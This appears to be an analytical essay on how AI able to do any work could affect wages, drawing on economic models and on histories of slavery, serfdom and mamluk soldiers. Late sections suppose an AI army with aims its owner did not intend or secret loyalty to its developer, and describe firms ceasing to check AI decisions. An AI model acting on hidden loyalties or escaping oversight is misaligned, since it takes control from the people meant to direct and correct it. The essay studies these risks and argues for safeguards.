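The longer machines take to learn a new kind of work, the more that work helps people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each year an economy creates new kinds of work for 2% of its workers. If machines take 30 years to learn each kind, 60% of workers can be in jobs that machines haven't yet learned. If machines take five years, the figure is 10%. If they take a week, it is about 0.04%, so almost nobody could make a living from new kinds of work, even though they would appear as often as before.

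New work stops protecting people once AI can learn an unfamiliar task as quickly and as well as they can, and at no higher cost. An AI that knew a great deal but was bad at unfamiliar problems would still leave people the early years of every new occupation, since somebody has to do the work before there are examples to learn from. This roughly describes the models that did badly at learning Epoch AI's house style from a folder of charts.

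AI might not need to learn as fast as a person, since developers can copy a model that has learned a job. If a person takes three months to learn a job and an AI takes a year, people have only a nine-month head start.

### From the simplest task to the hardest

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, modelled what would happen to wages as AI approached this point. They divide all work into very small tasks, such as recognising the expression on a student's face, and order them by how much compute (processing power) a machine needs for each. This order often differs from how difficult people find the tasks. For example, adding two numbers takes a computer one operation, while walking over rough ground takes a great many.

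Machines can do every task up to some level of complexity, and that level rises over time. The economy needs all the tasks, and extra work on one is a poor substitute for work on another. Suppose there are 100 workers and 400 machines, and that a machine does any task within its reach exactly as well as a person. These numbers are invented, but the results follow from Korinek and Suh's formula. Output and wages are given as multiples of what a worker would produce and earn without machines.

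| Share of tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Workers' share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.2 | 2.6 | 80% |
| 60% | 4.0 | 2.6 | 64% |
| 70% | 4.7 | 2.0 | 42% |
| 80% | 5.0 | 1.0 | 20% |
| 100% | 5.0 | 1.0 | 20% |

Wages rise at first because workers can concentrate on the tasks machines can't do, which limit total output. If there are 100 tasks, 100 workers and 400 machines, and machines can do half the tasks, each of those gets eight machines while each of the others gets only two workers. When machines can do 80 tasks, every task gets either five machines or five workers. Beyond that point there are too few human-only tasks to occupy all the workers, so some have to work alongside the machines, where they are worth no more than a machine. Wages therefore collapse while machines still can't do a fifth of all tasks.

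More machines would postpone the collapse in wages. With 900 machines instead of 400, wages would not collapse until machines could do 90% of tasks. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation, which eventually makes labour less scarce, and investment, which makes it scarcer again.

The result of the race depends partly on whether the complexity of human tasks has a limit. It probably does if thinking is a form of computation, because brains are finite. In that case, machines eventually learn every task, and wages collapse however much people invest. Korinek and Suh simulate full automation within 20 years and within five, the range the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023. In the five-year scenario, wages collapse after about three years. Output later grows by 18% a year in both scenarios.

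If there is no limit, machines never run out of tasks to learn, and the outcome depends on how fast they learn them. With the values used in the simulations, wages grow by 2% a year, roughly the rate in rich countries over the past century, if machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year. Faster automation is better for wages until it reaches 9% a year. Above 18% a year, wages collapse, even though there are always some tasks that only people can do.

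Wages can also collapse and then recover. In another simulation, AI quickly learns most tasks, but a long tail of difficult ones remains, perhaps because law or custom reserves them for people. Wages fall, then start growing again after about nine years, once there is enough new capital to make labour scarce.

The model is much less informative about how low wages would go. In the table, they end up exactly where they would be if machines had never existed, because of how the formula is set up. The economist Phil Trammell calls this part of the calculation misguided. The calculation has to hold something constant while machines become able to replace people, and economic theory doesn't determine what. Equally reasonable choices give a much higher or lower final wage. According to Trammell, Korinek confirmed in discussion that there was no particular reason for the choice made in the model.

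### More work for everyone?

A common objection to models like this is that the amount of work isn't fixed. Suppose there are 200 million jobs today and people do half of them. If there is enough work in future for a billion workers, human or artificial, people could do only a tenth of it and still have 100 million jobs.

This is a good reply to the claim that a falling human share of work must mean unemployment, but Korinek and Suh don't make that claim. In their simulations, output grows enormously and everyone who wants a job has one, but the wage falls because an extra worker adds no more than an extra machine.

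The model holds the list of basic tasks fixed. Korinek and Suh accept that technology creates new jobs but argue that these only recombine things people could already do. For example, writing prompts for an AI was a new job, but it consists of deciding what you want, typing, reading the answer and judging whether to try again. If machines can do each of those tasks, they can presumably do the next job made out of them. Combining abilities may be harder than this suggests, since AI models can meet most of a project's individual requirements and still fail to deliver an acceptable project.

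### The price of a replacement

Restrepo, whose description of skills as sets of tasks helped to define a universal labourer, asks what would happen to wages in the very long run if AI could do all useful work but each task required compute, and the total amount of compute kept growing.

He calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more and more of it. Producing energy, moving goods and advancing science are likely examples. Other work is supplementary, meaning the economy can grow indefinitely even if the amount of that work stays the same. He suggests hospitality, crafts and perhaps academic economics as examples.

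Restrepo shows that machines eventually do at least some of all the bottleneck work. If people alone did one part of it, their number would limit everything else, and it would be worth almost any amount of compute to help them. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, output becomes:

Y = A × (Q + c₁H₁ + c₂H₂ + …)

Q is the total amount of compute and A is the output per unit of compute. H₁ is the number of people with a particular skill, c₁ is the compute needed to replace one of them, and so on for every other skill. People and machines used to multiply each other's output, but here their contributions are added together, so a worker is worth the same as the compute needed to replace them.

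Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a unit of compute produces $1 worth of goods, and that replacing a carpenter for an hour takes 30 units and replacing a clerk takes 2. Their wages will settle at $30 and $2 an hour. People earn most by doing whichever of their tasks would take the most compute, so a clerk who also knows carpentry would earn more by switching. Versatility therefore still has value in this model, and a person who could do every job could earn up to the cost of replacing a human in the job that takes the most compute.

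Wages stop growing with the economy. For example, an economy might have 1,000 units of compute and 100 workers, each of whom would take 10 units to replace. Output is $2,000 an hour, and half of it goes to the workers, who earn $10 an hour each. If compute grows to 99,000 units, output rises to $100,000 an hour, but each worker still earns $10 an hour and the workers' combined share falls to 1%.

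This ceiling also applies to supplementary work. If it paid more than the cost of the compute needed to replace the worker, firms would automate it. People may keep doing some of it indefinitely, but only because so many are willing to do it that using a machine isn't worthwhile.

In Restrepo's model, workers as a group still earn at least as much as they did before AI. If they didn't, some of them could set up a zone without AI, work as they used to and earn their old wages. The result applies to total wages, so many individuals could still lose. It also assumes that labour and compute are the only scarce resources. But people in the zone would need land and energy, and might have to outbid the AI economy for them.

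The ceiling on wages may be high or low, depending on how much compute it takes to replace a worker. Restrepo cites estimates that all the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second, and that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. On those figures, the computers are equivalent to between 1,000 and 100,000 brains, which would leave human labour very valuable. But an AI may need far less computation than a brain performs to do a person's job. A report summarised in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* (2026) estimates that the AI chips shipped through 2027 will have enough memory to run 33 to 171 million copies of a leading model at once, or billions of copies of more efficient ones.

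The ceiling is also falling quickly. Epoch AI found that the cost of a given level of AI performance on tests of maths, science and games of skill has dropped about 13-fold a year since 2023. If the cost of replacing a clerk started at $26 an hour and fell that fast, it would be $2 an hour after a year. Restrepo assumes that the compute each task needs eventually stops falling, so his formula describes what happens after that.

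How painful the change would be depends largely on whether compute or algorithms limit automation. If AI can do the work but compute is scarce, firms automate gradually and wages move smoothly. If compute is plentiful but a better algorithm is needed, a breakthrough can automate an occupation's last task at once, and wages drop suddenly because its workers have no other tasks to move to. Compute looks scarce at the moment. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out in a June 2026 interview with Trammell and the economist Alex Imas that renting one widely used AI chip costs more than it did three years earlier, though much better chips now exist.

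### Machines that make machines

Unlike a loom, which can only weave cloth, a machine that can do any work can also build more machines like itself. An economy of these universal labourers could therefore grow much faster than any before it.

People can make more people, but slowly. A commenter on Tabarrok's essay about horses estimated that a new human worker takes about 20 years and $300,000 to produce, while another AI worker can be started in about 20 minutes. The AI does need a chip to run on and, for physical work, a robot. Joint Vienna Institute's *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024), a set of Korinek's slides, describes three periods. When most people farmed, labour could multiply, but land was the bottleneck. In the industrial age, machines could multiply, but labour couldn't keep up. With advanced AI, both machines and labour can multiply.

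To see how fast the number of robots could grow, suppose that making a robot takes two years of a robot's work, from mining the ore to final assembly. If robots spend half their time making more robots, each makes a quarter of a robot a year. If 5% wear out each year, their number grows by 20% a year. A hundred robots become about 620 in ten years and over 900,000 in fifty.

Now suppose that one step still needs a person: every new robot must pass a safety inspection, and there are only enough inspectors to check 500 a year. Growth starts to slow once there are 2,000 robots and stops at 10,000, when the 500 new ones each year only replace those that wear out. This one human step ends the rapid growth, even though robots still do nearly all the work. *Automation, Partial and Full* (Growiec, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion. When a complex task is partly automated, demand rises for people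 to do the rest of it, and they become the bottleneck. Full automation removes that bottleneck and reduces the demand for people.

No industry seems to have reached that stage. Trammell told Patel that in a sense nothing has yet been completely automated, because people still do much of the work further down the supply chain. About half of what Americans pay for computers and electronics still goes to workers, counting the labour that goes into the parts and machines as well as the final assembly, and that share has been stable. If it began to fall towards zero, that would be good evidence that machines were starting to make more machines without people.

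Growth could be faster still if AI also did scientific research. More machines would then improve technology, which would in turn help produce more machines. In one version of Korinek and Suh's model, this feedback makes output and wages infinite within a finite time. That is impossible, so the model must stop applying at some point. AI also does research in Restrepo's model, but growth there doesn't keep accelerating. For example, if compute grows by 30% a year and ideas become harder to find at a moderate rate, output might grow by 45% a year.

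The two models give different results mainly because they make different assumptions about investment. Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given, so a richer economy in his model doesn't build chips any faster. Korinek and Suh let people invest part of what they produce, which is closer to the idea of machines that make machines. In both models, better technology raises wages even while workers' share of output shrinks.

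### When land and energy run short

Machines that can copy themselves still need land, minerals and energy. Korinek and Suh add such a resource to their model and give it a tenth of all income. Even in the slow scenario, where wages would otherwise rise forever, they now peak after about 10 years, and labour is no longer scarce after 25 years. Growth eventually stops too, because each additional machine adds less.

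In their formula, if the total number of workers and machines grows a thousandfold on the same amount of land, and technology doesn't improve, wages fall by only half. But the rent on land rises about 500-fold because so many machines are using it, so each worker can afford only a thousandth as much land as before. People need land to grow food, so this could be a disaster for them.

Matthew Barnett argues more broadly in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that AI workers could multiply as fast as firms can make chips, while roads, railways and factories take much longer to build. Each worker would then have fewer of these to work with, which could push wages down. When only humans worked, wages couldn't stay below the cost of food for long, because the population would shrink until labour was scarce again. If AI can replace people, the lower limit on wages becomes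 the cost of running an AI, which could be much less than the cost of feeding a person.

Barnett accepts that new technology could outweigh all this for many years. He doesn't think it can do so forever, since growth of just 1% a year would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100.

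The argument about physical limits is convincing but matters little for the next 20 years, or probably the next 100. Over those periods, the shortage of roads and factories matters more, and AI could also help build them. Trammell adds that natural resources currently account for a small share of income, so they should put little downward pressure on wages unless the economy changes a great deal.

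### Some wage or a living wage

Tabarrok argues that human labour will keep its value even if AI can do every task. The most familiar part of the argument is comparative advantage. Even the best AI can't do everything at once, so it would leave some work for people, just as there was still useful work for horses after they were outclassed.

He thinks something similar has already happened. Over the past three centuries, population growth, cities and better communications have put the average worker in competition with tens or hundreds of millions of extra people, many of them better at everything. Yet the incomes of less skilled workers rose a lot. He also points out that workers have received roughly 50–60% of output for at least 200 years, even though machines now do nearly all the tasks that people did in 1800.

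Charles Dillon replies in *On comparative advantage and AGI* that, as with horses, comparative advantage doesn't determine what anyone gets paid. About a billion people in Africa can't afford a healthy diet today, although comparative advantage applies to them as much as to anyone. He argues that if AI were cheap enough and easy enough to copy, the market wage for human labour could approach zero even while people still had a comparative advantage in something. Tabarrok largely accepts this, and writes that his own argument "is plausible and supported by history but it's not a mathematical deduction".

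Trammell's historical comparison is better than it may look. He points out that adding robots that can do all human work is much like adding people. If enough tools and buildings are added too, and land isn't scarce, wages needn't fall. Many people ask why anyone would hire them when a robot can do the same work for the price of a kilowatt-hour of electricity. He answers that the electricity would become very valuable because it could power an hour of skilled work. That would make the owners of power stations rich, but it wouldn't in itself make anyone else's work worth less.

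The comparison fails if there isn't enough land or energy for the newcomers, or if investors stop buying tools for people. Trammell shows that investors can stop buying these tools even when nothing is scarce. Suppose a firm has one production line that people run and another that runs without them. If only the automatic line keeps improving, the firm will move its money and machines there, and the people left on the old line will produce less and less. Tabarrok is therefore assuming that people will be able to use the new capital when he says it will make workers more productive, as the tractor did.

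He also argues that AI won't be a perfect substitute for people, because it may be 1,000 times as good as a human at programming but only twice as good at economics. *Why humans are probably not headed for the glue factory*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, agrees that the prediction of human obsolescence rests almost entirely on treating AI as a perfect substitute. But in Restrepo's model, wages can't rise above the cost of a replacement even if AI is far better at some tasks than at others, so uneven ability helps people only if replacing them at some tasks stays expensive.

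The steady share of output that went to workers is also weaker evidence than it seems. Throughout those 200 years the economy couldn't grow without people, so we can't infer from that period what would happen if it could. Workers can also earn more from a smaller share if output grows enough. For example, 40% of an output of 200 is 80, which is more than 60% of an output of 100. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that a falling share accounted for 16% of the growth in real US wages between 1954 and 2019, and that more automation should raise wages in all twelve of the rich countries they studied. Their result assumes that markets are competitive and that doubling all the labour and capital would double output. It also depends on how much capital there is per worker, so it doesn't mean that wages would keep rising all the way to full automation.

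### Paying for a person

Customers' preference for human service may matter more in future than it has so far. Imas calls the work this preference supports the "relational sector", and thinks the sector could be much larger than the usual examples of dancers and athletes suggest. For instance, AI might do nearly all of a doctor's job, but patients might still pay extra to hear the diagnosis from a human.

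MIT FutureTech's *What will be scarce?* (2026), the opening of an essay by Imas, gives the example of Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making and cut staff, then decided that this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas. This is one company's decision, and part of the reason may be that the machines weren't good enough. An experiment that Imas described to Patel gives more direct evidence. People bid real money for a one-of-a-kind art print, and they valued it much more if a person had made it than if AI had. When they learned that there were 500 copies, the value of the human print fell a lot, while that of the AI print didn't change. Imas concludes that people were paying for a connection with the artist. If so, the premium for human work may shrink when an artist tries to sell to thousands of customers.

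Patel argued that relying on such work is a problem because money flows out of it. A barista spends some wages on haircuts and concerts but also buys things that machines make, and machines don't buy coffee. Human services could therefore keep shrinking as a share of the economy.

Human services could shrink as a share of spending and still support good wages. Suppose people receive $700 from owning machines and spend 30% of their total income on each other's services. Their wages are then $300, which is 30% of their $1,000 total income. If income from machines grows tenfold to $7,000 and the share spent on human services falls to 5%, wages rise to about $368. If the share falls below about 4%, wages are lower than they were at the start. Wages therefore depend heavily on how fast that share falls as people get richer, and Imas says that economists don't have the data to estimate this.

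Trammell expects the share to get very small. He asked Patel's listeners to imagine an economist in Mongolia centuries ago who knew that machines would one day make everything cheap. The economist might have predicted that people would soon have all the yogurt, yurts and transport they wanted, and would spend the rest of their money on singers. But people found thousands of new things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. AI will probably invent new products too.

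Laws and customs could also protect some jobs. Korinek and Suh call work that society reserves for humans "nostalgic", with priests and judges as examples, and find that enough of it would keep wages growing even after machines could do everything. The protection might not last, because if AI judges became clearly fairer than human ones, it would be hard to justify sending anyone to prison on a human's decision. Slowing automation in general would also protect wages, but in their simulation the economy eventually loses nearly all the output it could have had.

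Very low wages wouldn't necessarily make people poor. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make wages collapse but leave most people much better off, because they can also get income from investments and other sources. Their company, Mechanize, has a commercial interest in automation, but Trammell also guesses that most people will eventually live on investments or redistribution, even if wages stay high. Someone with no investments would then depend on other people's willingness to share.

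## Who holds power when general labour can be owned?

If wages collapse, people without investments will depend on the owners of the machines, or on a government that can tax those owners. A loom gives its owner control over some cloth, whereas labour that can do almost anything gives its owner control over almost everything labour can produce, including food, administration and military force. The closest precedents for owning such labour are slavery and serfdom. Aristotle thought slavery would be unnecessary only if tools could work by themselves.

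### Owning people who can learn anything

Suppose a landowner commands 1,000 people who can learn any ordinary work. In August, 900 of them bring in the harvest. In October, 300 build a granary while 50 keep accounts and collect rents, and in spring 400 march against a neighbour. The army uses only labour that the landowner already had, and if it wins, the landowner gets the neighbour's land and workers too. Specialised equipment gives much less power of this kind, because the landowner can't switch a mill from grinding grain to collecting rents or fighting.

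The Romans used enslaved people almost this widely. According to *The Making of Roman Slavery*, from a history textbook, enslaved people worked in mines and quarries, but also as teachers, doctors, business agents and skilled artisans. The emperor's slaves worked in the state bureaucracy and kept Rome's water supply running.

Even a skilled slave could struggle as an administrator, because many free Romans wouldn't take orders from one. National Geographic describes an enslaved official called Septimianus, whose job included giving directions to soldiers. He complained to his superior that the soldiers and local magistrates were ignoring his letters and had said they would ignore the superior's too.

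### Why scarce workers lost their freedom

Owning people is most profitable when free workers would be expensive. Domar (1969) argued in *The Causes of Slavery* that free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work can't all exist together. Suppose a family can grow 100 sacks of grain a year on land nobody else is using. It will work for a landowner only if he pays at least 100 sacks, which leaves him nothing. If the law forbids the family to leave, the landowner can take 50 sacks and let the family live on the rest.

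Domar's main example is Russia, where peasants were free before 1550 and serfs a hundred years later. The government was fighting long wars and couldn't pay its soldiers from taxes, so it gave them land that peasants were supposed to work. But the conquest of the Volga region, which began in 1552, opened up better land, and many peasants left for it. Great landowners also lured peasants away from the soldiers' estates by offering privileges and protection. The government gradually took away the peasants' right to move, which ended the competition for their labour.

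The Black Death is an obvious problem for this theory, because it made labour scarce across Europe after 1348, yet serfdom didn't return in England. Domar admits his hypothesis is of little use there. Scarcity gives landowners a motive for tying workers down, but they also need a government willing and able to do it.

Klein and Ogilvie (2017), in *Was Domar Right?*, use a later model in which labour scarcity has two opposite effects. It makes each serf's work more valuable to the landlord, but also raises what the serf could earn elsewhere, such as in a town, which makes the serf harder to exploit. They tested which effect was stronger using 1757 data on 11,349 Bohemian villages. Villages with more land per worker generally owed their landlords more forced labour, though the effect was not huge.

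All these villages were under the same laws, so the study can help explain how hard landlords pressed their serfs but not why some countries had serfdom at all. To explain forced labour in Russia, Europe and the Indian Ocean region, Stanziani, in *Bondage*, points to economic growth that needed a great deal of labour, and rejects labour scarcity as the cause.

Domar also explains why slavery could survive even if free people worked better. An owner who cares only about profit will free a slave if

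P(free) − P(slave) > W(free) − W(slave)

An owner choosing between a slave and a free worker compares what each produces with what each costs. Suppose a free worker produces 120 and earns 80, while a slave produces 90 and costs 30 to keep. The free worker produces 30 more but costs 50 more, so the owner keeps the slave. Domar found no good evidence that American slavery was dying out just before the Civil War.

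If the population keeps growing until land runs short, free workers' wages fall towards subsistence. A free worker then costs little more than a slave, so there is no point in owning anyone. Domar writes that people become free "provided they stay poor". Bondage was therefore partly a sign that human labour was valuable, and its absence doesn't mean that workers have much power.

### Threats and careful work

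Fenoaltea (1984), in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*, argues that threats work much better for some tasks than for others. A frightened person may carry more baskets of ore, and an overseer can count the baskets. But fear makes people worse at delicate work, and a resentful worker can do expensive damage. For such work, owners do better to offer rewards, such as money or a chance of freedom.

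Vineyards show how much can depend on a worker's care. By Fenoaltea's figures, one Roman slave could tend vines that cost about five times the slave's price to plant. The easily damaged property that an enslaved American worked with was typically worth only about a quarter of an average slave's price.

Mining fits the theory well. At the silver mines of Potosí, in what is now Bolivia, unfree workers carried and ground the ore, while the skilled men who cut it from the rock were free. In the Chocó region of Colombia, miners recovered precious metal from loose deposits, which took more care than strength, and enslaved miners there gained their freedom unusually often. Bohemia fits less well, because landlords there also used forced labour in glassmaking and brewing, though the serfs may have mostly done the heavier jobs.

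An owner who relies on threats therefore doesn't get the full range of work a person can do. To get the rest, the owner has to offer the worker some other reason to cooperate, which gives skilled slaves a little bargaining power.

Adaptability also makes people hard to keep in bondage. Someone who can learn to run a sugar mill can also learn to break it, forge a pass or fight with captured muskets. Domar notes that Russian serfs often ran away, and that fear of this could restrain their owners. In the French sugar colony of Saint-Domingue, enslaved people revolted in 1791 and founded the independent state of Haiti in 1804.

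### The soldiers who took over Egypt

Owners ran the greatest risk when they used enslaved people as soldiers. Petry's *The Mamluk Sultanate* describes how Muslim rulers bought slaves from non-Muslim lands and trained them to fight. These soldiers were called mamluks, from an Arabic word meaning "one owned". Rulers kept them apart from the local population and expected them to be loyal because they owed their status to the ruler.

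Al-Salih Ayyub, the sultan of Egypt from 1240 to 1249, bought more than 1,000 slave-soldiers, called mamluks, as his bodyguard. Mamluk units defeated a French invasion around the time of his death, but his heir planned to replace their officers with his own men. The mamluks overthrew him, and mamluks went on to rule Egypt and Syria until 1517. Petry writes that few regimes managed to restrict slave-soldiers to military work only.

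Mamluks may also have reduced everyone else's power over the sultan. According to the political scientist Blattman, European kings couldn't afford enough mercenaries, so they depended on nobles for their armies, and the nobles could demand limits on royal power. Blaydes and Chaney argue in *The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise* (2013) that sultans with slave armies needed their local notables less and so had less reason to bargain with them.

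Blaydes and Chaney argue that limits on royal power made European politics more stable. As evidence, they show that reigns were about equally long in western Europe and the Islamic world in the eighth century, but that Christian kings later lasted longer than sultans.

This is probably the closest historical parallel to a ruler replacing subjects with AI, but the evidence is indirect. Mamluks sometimes overthrew their own sultans, which would have shortened reigns even if the notables' weakness made no difference. The length of a reign is also a poor measure of how a ruler treated ordinary people, and the European nobles who gained bargaining power were often serf-owners themselves.

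### Does being needed bring rights?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends this argument to whole populations. Governments have always needed people to work, pay taxes and fight. Citing the historian Charles Tilly, the paper argues that this dependence encouraged governments to provide schools and extend political rights. Even a dictatorship needs human police and soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd that could include their relatives.

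Kulveit and colleagues support this with the example of "rentier states", which are funded largely by income such as oil revenue. These governments need less tax from their citizens and can use this income to buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. They also point to South Korea and Taiwan, where authoritarian governments invested in education and democracy followed about two generations later.

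These cases make the theory plausible, but they are weak evidence that being needed produces political rights. Russian landowners needed peasants badly, which is largely why the peasants lost their freedom. British industry depended for decades on workers who couldn't vote. But New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without needing them as soldiers.

People seem to benefit from being needed mainly when they can refuse to cooperate and the ruler can't easily force them. After the Black Death, an English peasant could often find another employer, whereas a Russian peasant in 1650 couldn't legally leave, and running away was dangerous.

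Kulveit and colleagues also make the more modest claim that any society dependent on human labour will eventually collapse if it fails to meet people's basic needs. This must be true in extreme cases, because a country that starved all its farmers would run out of food. But this dependence limits governments only loosely. The Soviet government let millions of peasants starve in 1932–33 and stayed in power for almost sixty more years.

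### If owners no longer need people

In *The Turing Trap* (2022), Brynjolfsson argues that workers have power partly because much useful knowledge exists only in their heads. An engineer who is the only person able to keep a power station running can ask for higher pay and a say in how it is run. The company can't buy the engineer's knowledge the way it buys a turbine. But if an AI learns the job, the company can own that knowledge, copy it and sell it.

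In the "trap", people without power cannot improve their position. Brynjolfsson accepts that a fully automated economy could share its wealth widely. But people who received a share would have little power to stop anyone from taking it away, because they would have nothing that the owners needed.

Brynjolfsson would prefer companies to build AI that helps people do new things. He imagines the mythical inventor Daedalus automating all the work of ancient Greece, including pottery, herding and bloodletting. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure and clay pots but no modern medicine, because most of the value created since then has come from new products.

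This is a good reason to create new tasks and not just automate old ones, but the new tasks would protect workers only until machines learned them too.

Laine (2024), in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (also known as "Capital, AGI, and human ambition"), starts from how hard it is to buy talent. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX, and Blue Origin had much more money for most of its history, but SpaceX has been far more successful. Talented people are rare, hard to identify and often unwilling to work on whatever a rich person wants. AI workers could be copied and would mostly do as they were told, so money would buy results much more reliably.

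People who start with little money would then lose their main way of gaining influence. Governments would also lose a reason to look after them. Since the Industrial Revolution, a state that wanted to compete with its rivals has needed skilled workers and a prosperous middle class. If AI did the work, the same competition would encourage states to spend on AI instead of people. Laine thinks people would be "less a resource to be mined and more just irrelevant". Their position would resemble that of Domar's peasants, who became free when they were no longer worth owning.

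Some readers took Laine's essay to be mainly about inequality. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* sets out that version of the argument. If AI did all the work and gave everyone equally good investment advice, every fortune would grow at the same rate. After a thousandfold increase, someone who started with $10,000 would have $10 million and someone who started with $10 million would have $10 billion, so the second would still be 1,000 times as rich as the first.

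In practice, a person with no wages would probably have spent the $10,000 on food and rent long before then, so the gap would widen unless somebody redistributed the money. In a note added later, Laine says the main concern was the broader one that society as a whole would have less incentive to care about people and that those already in power would become harder to remove.

Kulveit and colleagues think even the owners could lose control. A firm that checks every decision its AI makes will be slower than a rival that doesn't, so firms gradually stop checking. Politicians rely on AI to draft laws that become too complicated for people to understand. AI companies use their profits to influence politics and public opinion, which brings them more profit. This could happen without any AI seizing power, and even if every system did what its user asked.

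People might remain comfortable while losing influence, or they might eventually be priced out of land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this.

Their argument is mostly about incentives, which people don't always follow. Governments banned child labour and the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer even though both were profitable. Military competition is harder to stop, because a country that keeps slow human commanders may fear losing a war to one that doesn't.

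### Coups with fewer accomplices

AI labour could also help someone take power suddenly. A coup usually needs many people, any of whom might report it. Suppose a plot needs 50 officers and each has an independent 5% chance of telling the government. The chance that all of them keep quiet is about 8%. If AI can do most of their work and the plot needs only five people, the chance rises to 77%.

The plotters would also need fewer soldiers willing to follow their orders. *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series that includes a revised version of Laine's essay, links to a report by the research organisation Forethought on how a small group could use AI to seize power.

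Laine isn't sure that AI would make coups easier overall. Fewer people would have to agree before an army could act, but a government could also write strict permissions into the software that controls it. Those permissions would make a coup harder for outsiders, but wouldn't help much if the plotter already ran the government. Kulveit and colleagues add that a government with good enough AI surveillance could stop protests before they grew, removing the threat of revolution.

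The mamluks, enslaved soldiers who seized power from their owners, show that owning an army doesn't guarantee control of it. An AI army wouldn't have a mamluk's resentments or career ambitions unless it acquired them in training. But it could have aims its owner didn't intend, and its developer could secretly make it loyal to someone else. Copies of the same model might also all fail in the same way, whereas human soldiers can disagree with each other.

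### Pensioners and oil funds

Pensioners are the most familiar counterexample to these arguments, since they suggest that people can be quite secure even when nobody needs their labour. Most do no paid work, yet in rich democracies they can vote, own property and go to court, and governments are reluctant to cut their pensions.

Workers support pensions partly because they have elderly parents and expect to retire themselves. If AI did all the work, that support would disappear, but nearly every voter would depend on similar payments and have a strong reason to defend them. This would protect people well as long as elections still decided who governed. At present, a leader who loses an election has to leave largely because officials, police and soldiers stop obeying. If AI did their jobs, someone would have to make sure that it also stopped obeying a leader who had lost.

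Institutions can also outlast the conditions that produced them. Domar points out that serfdom could continue long after free land had run out, and democracy might similarly survive after governments stopped needing workers. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, and much of the oil money goes into a public fund. Laine's best case is a richer but more unequal and static version of Norway. But Norway is only a partial test because it still needs its citizens to work and pay taxes.

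People with little power have sometimes gained from other people's principles. If Domar is right that American slavery was still profitable, its abolition needs a political or moral explanation. But enslaved people's labour and willingness to fight also mattered, since around 180,000 Black soldiers, many of them formerly enslaved, fought for the Union.

Generosity could also become very cheap. If AI made the world economy 100 times as large, 1% of its output would equal everything the world produces now. Laine estimates that if the wealth of American billionaires doubled 16 times, 1% of it could give everyone on Earth the equivalent of $500,000.

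The pressure of competition may be weaker than Laine and Kulveit and colleagues suggest, at least for a few decades. Suppose one country invests everything it can in AI and grows by 20% a year, while its rival spends a little on its people instead and grows by 19.8%. After 50 years, the rival's economy is only about 8% smaller. The difference matters much more if generosity costs a lot, or if a small lead is enough to win a war.

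Kulveit and colleagues object that redistribution moves the problem from the economy to the state. If citizens live on government payments and the government gets its revenue from taxes on AI companies, the government has a great deal of leverage over its citizens, who have very little over it.

Giving people shares in the machines could reduce this danger, since people wouldn't depend on one annual budget, but they could sell their shares. In 1992 Russia gave its citizens vouchers they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many sold the vouchers cheaply, which helped a few buyers gain control of large firms. A government could forbid such sales or keep the shares in an independent public fund.

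Shares, pensions and votes are worth much less if one person commands the police. The most urgent protection may therefore be legal limits on AI police and soldiers, such as requiring several independent authorities to approve their use and letting courts shut them down. These limits would be easiest to introduce while governments still need human police and soldiers, who can refuse to serve unless the limits are adopted.
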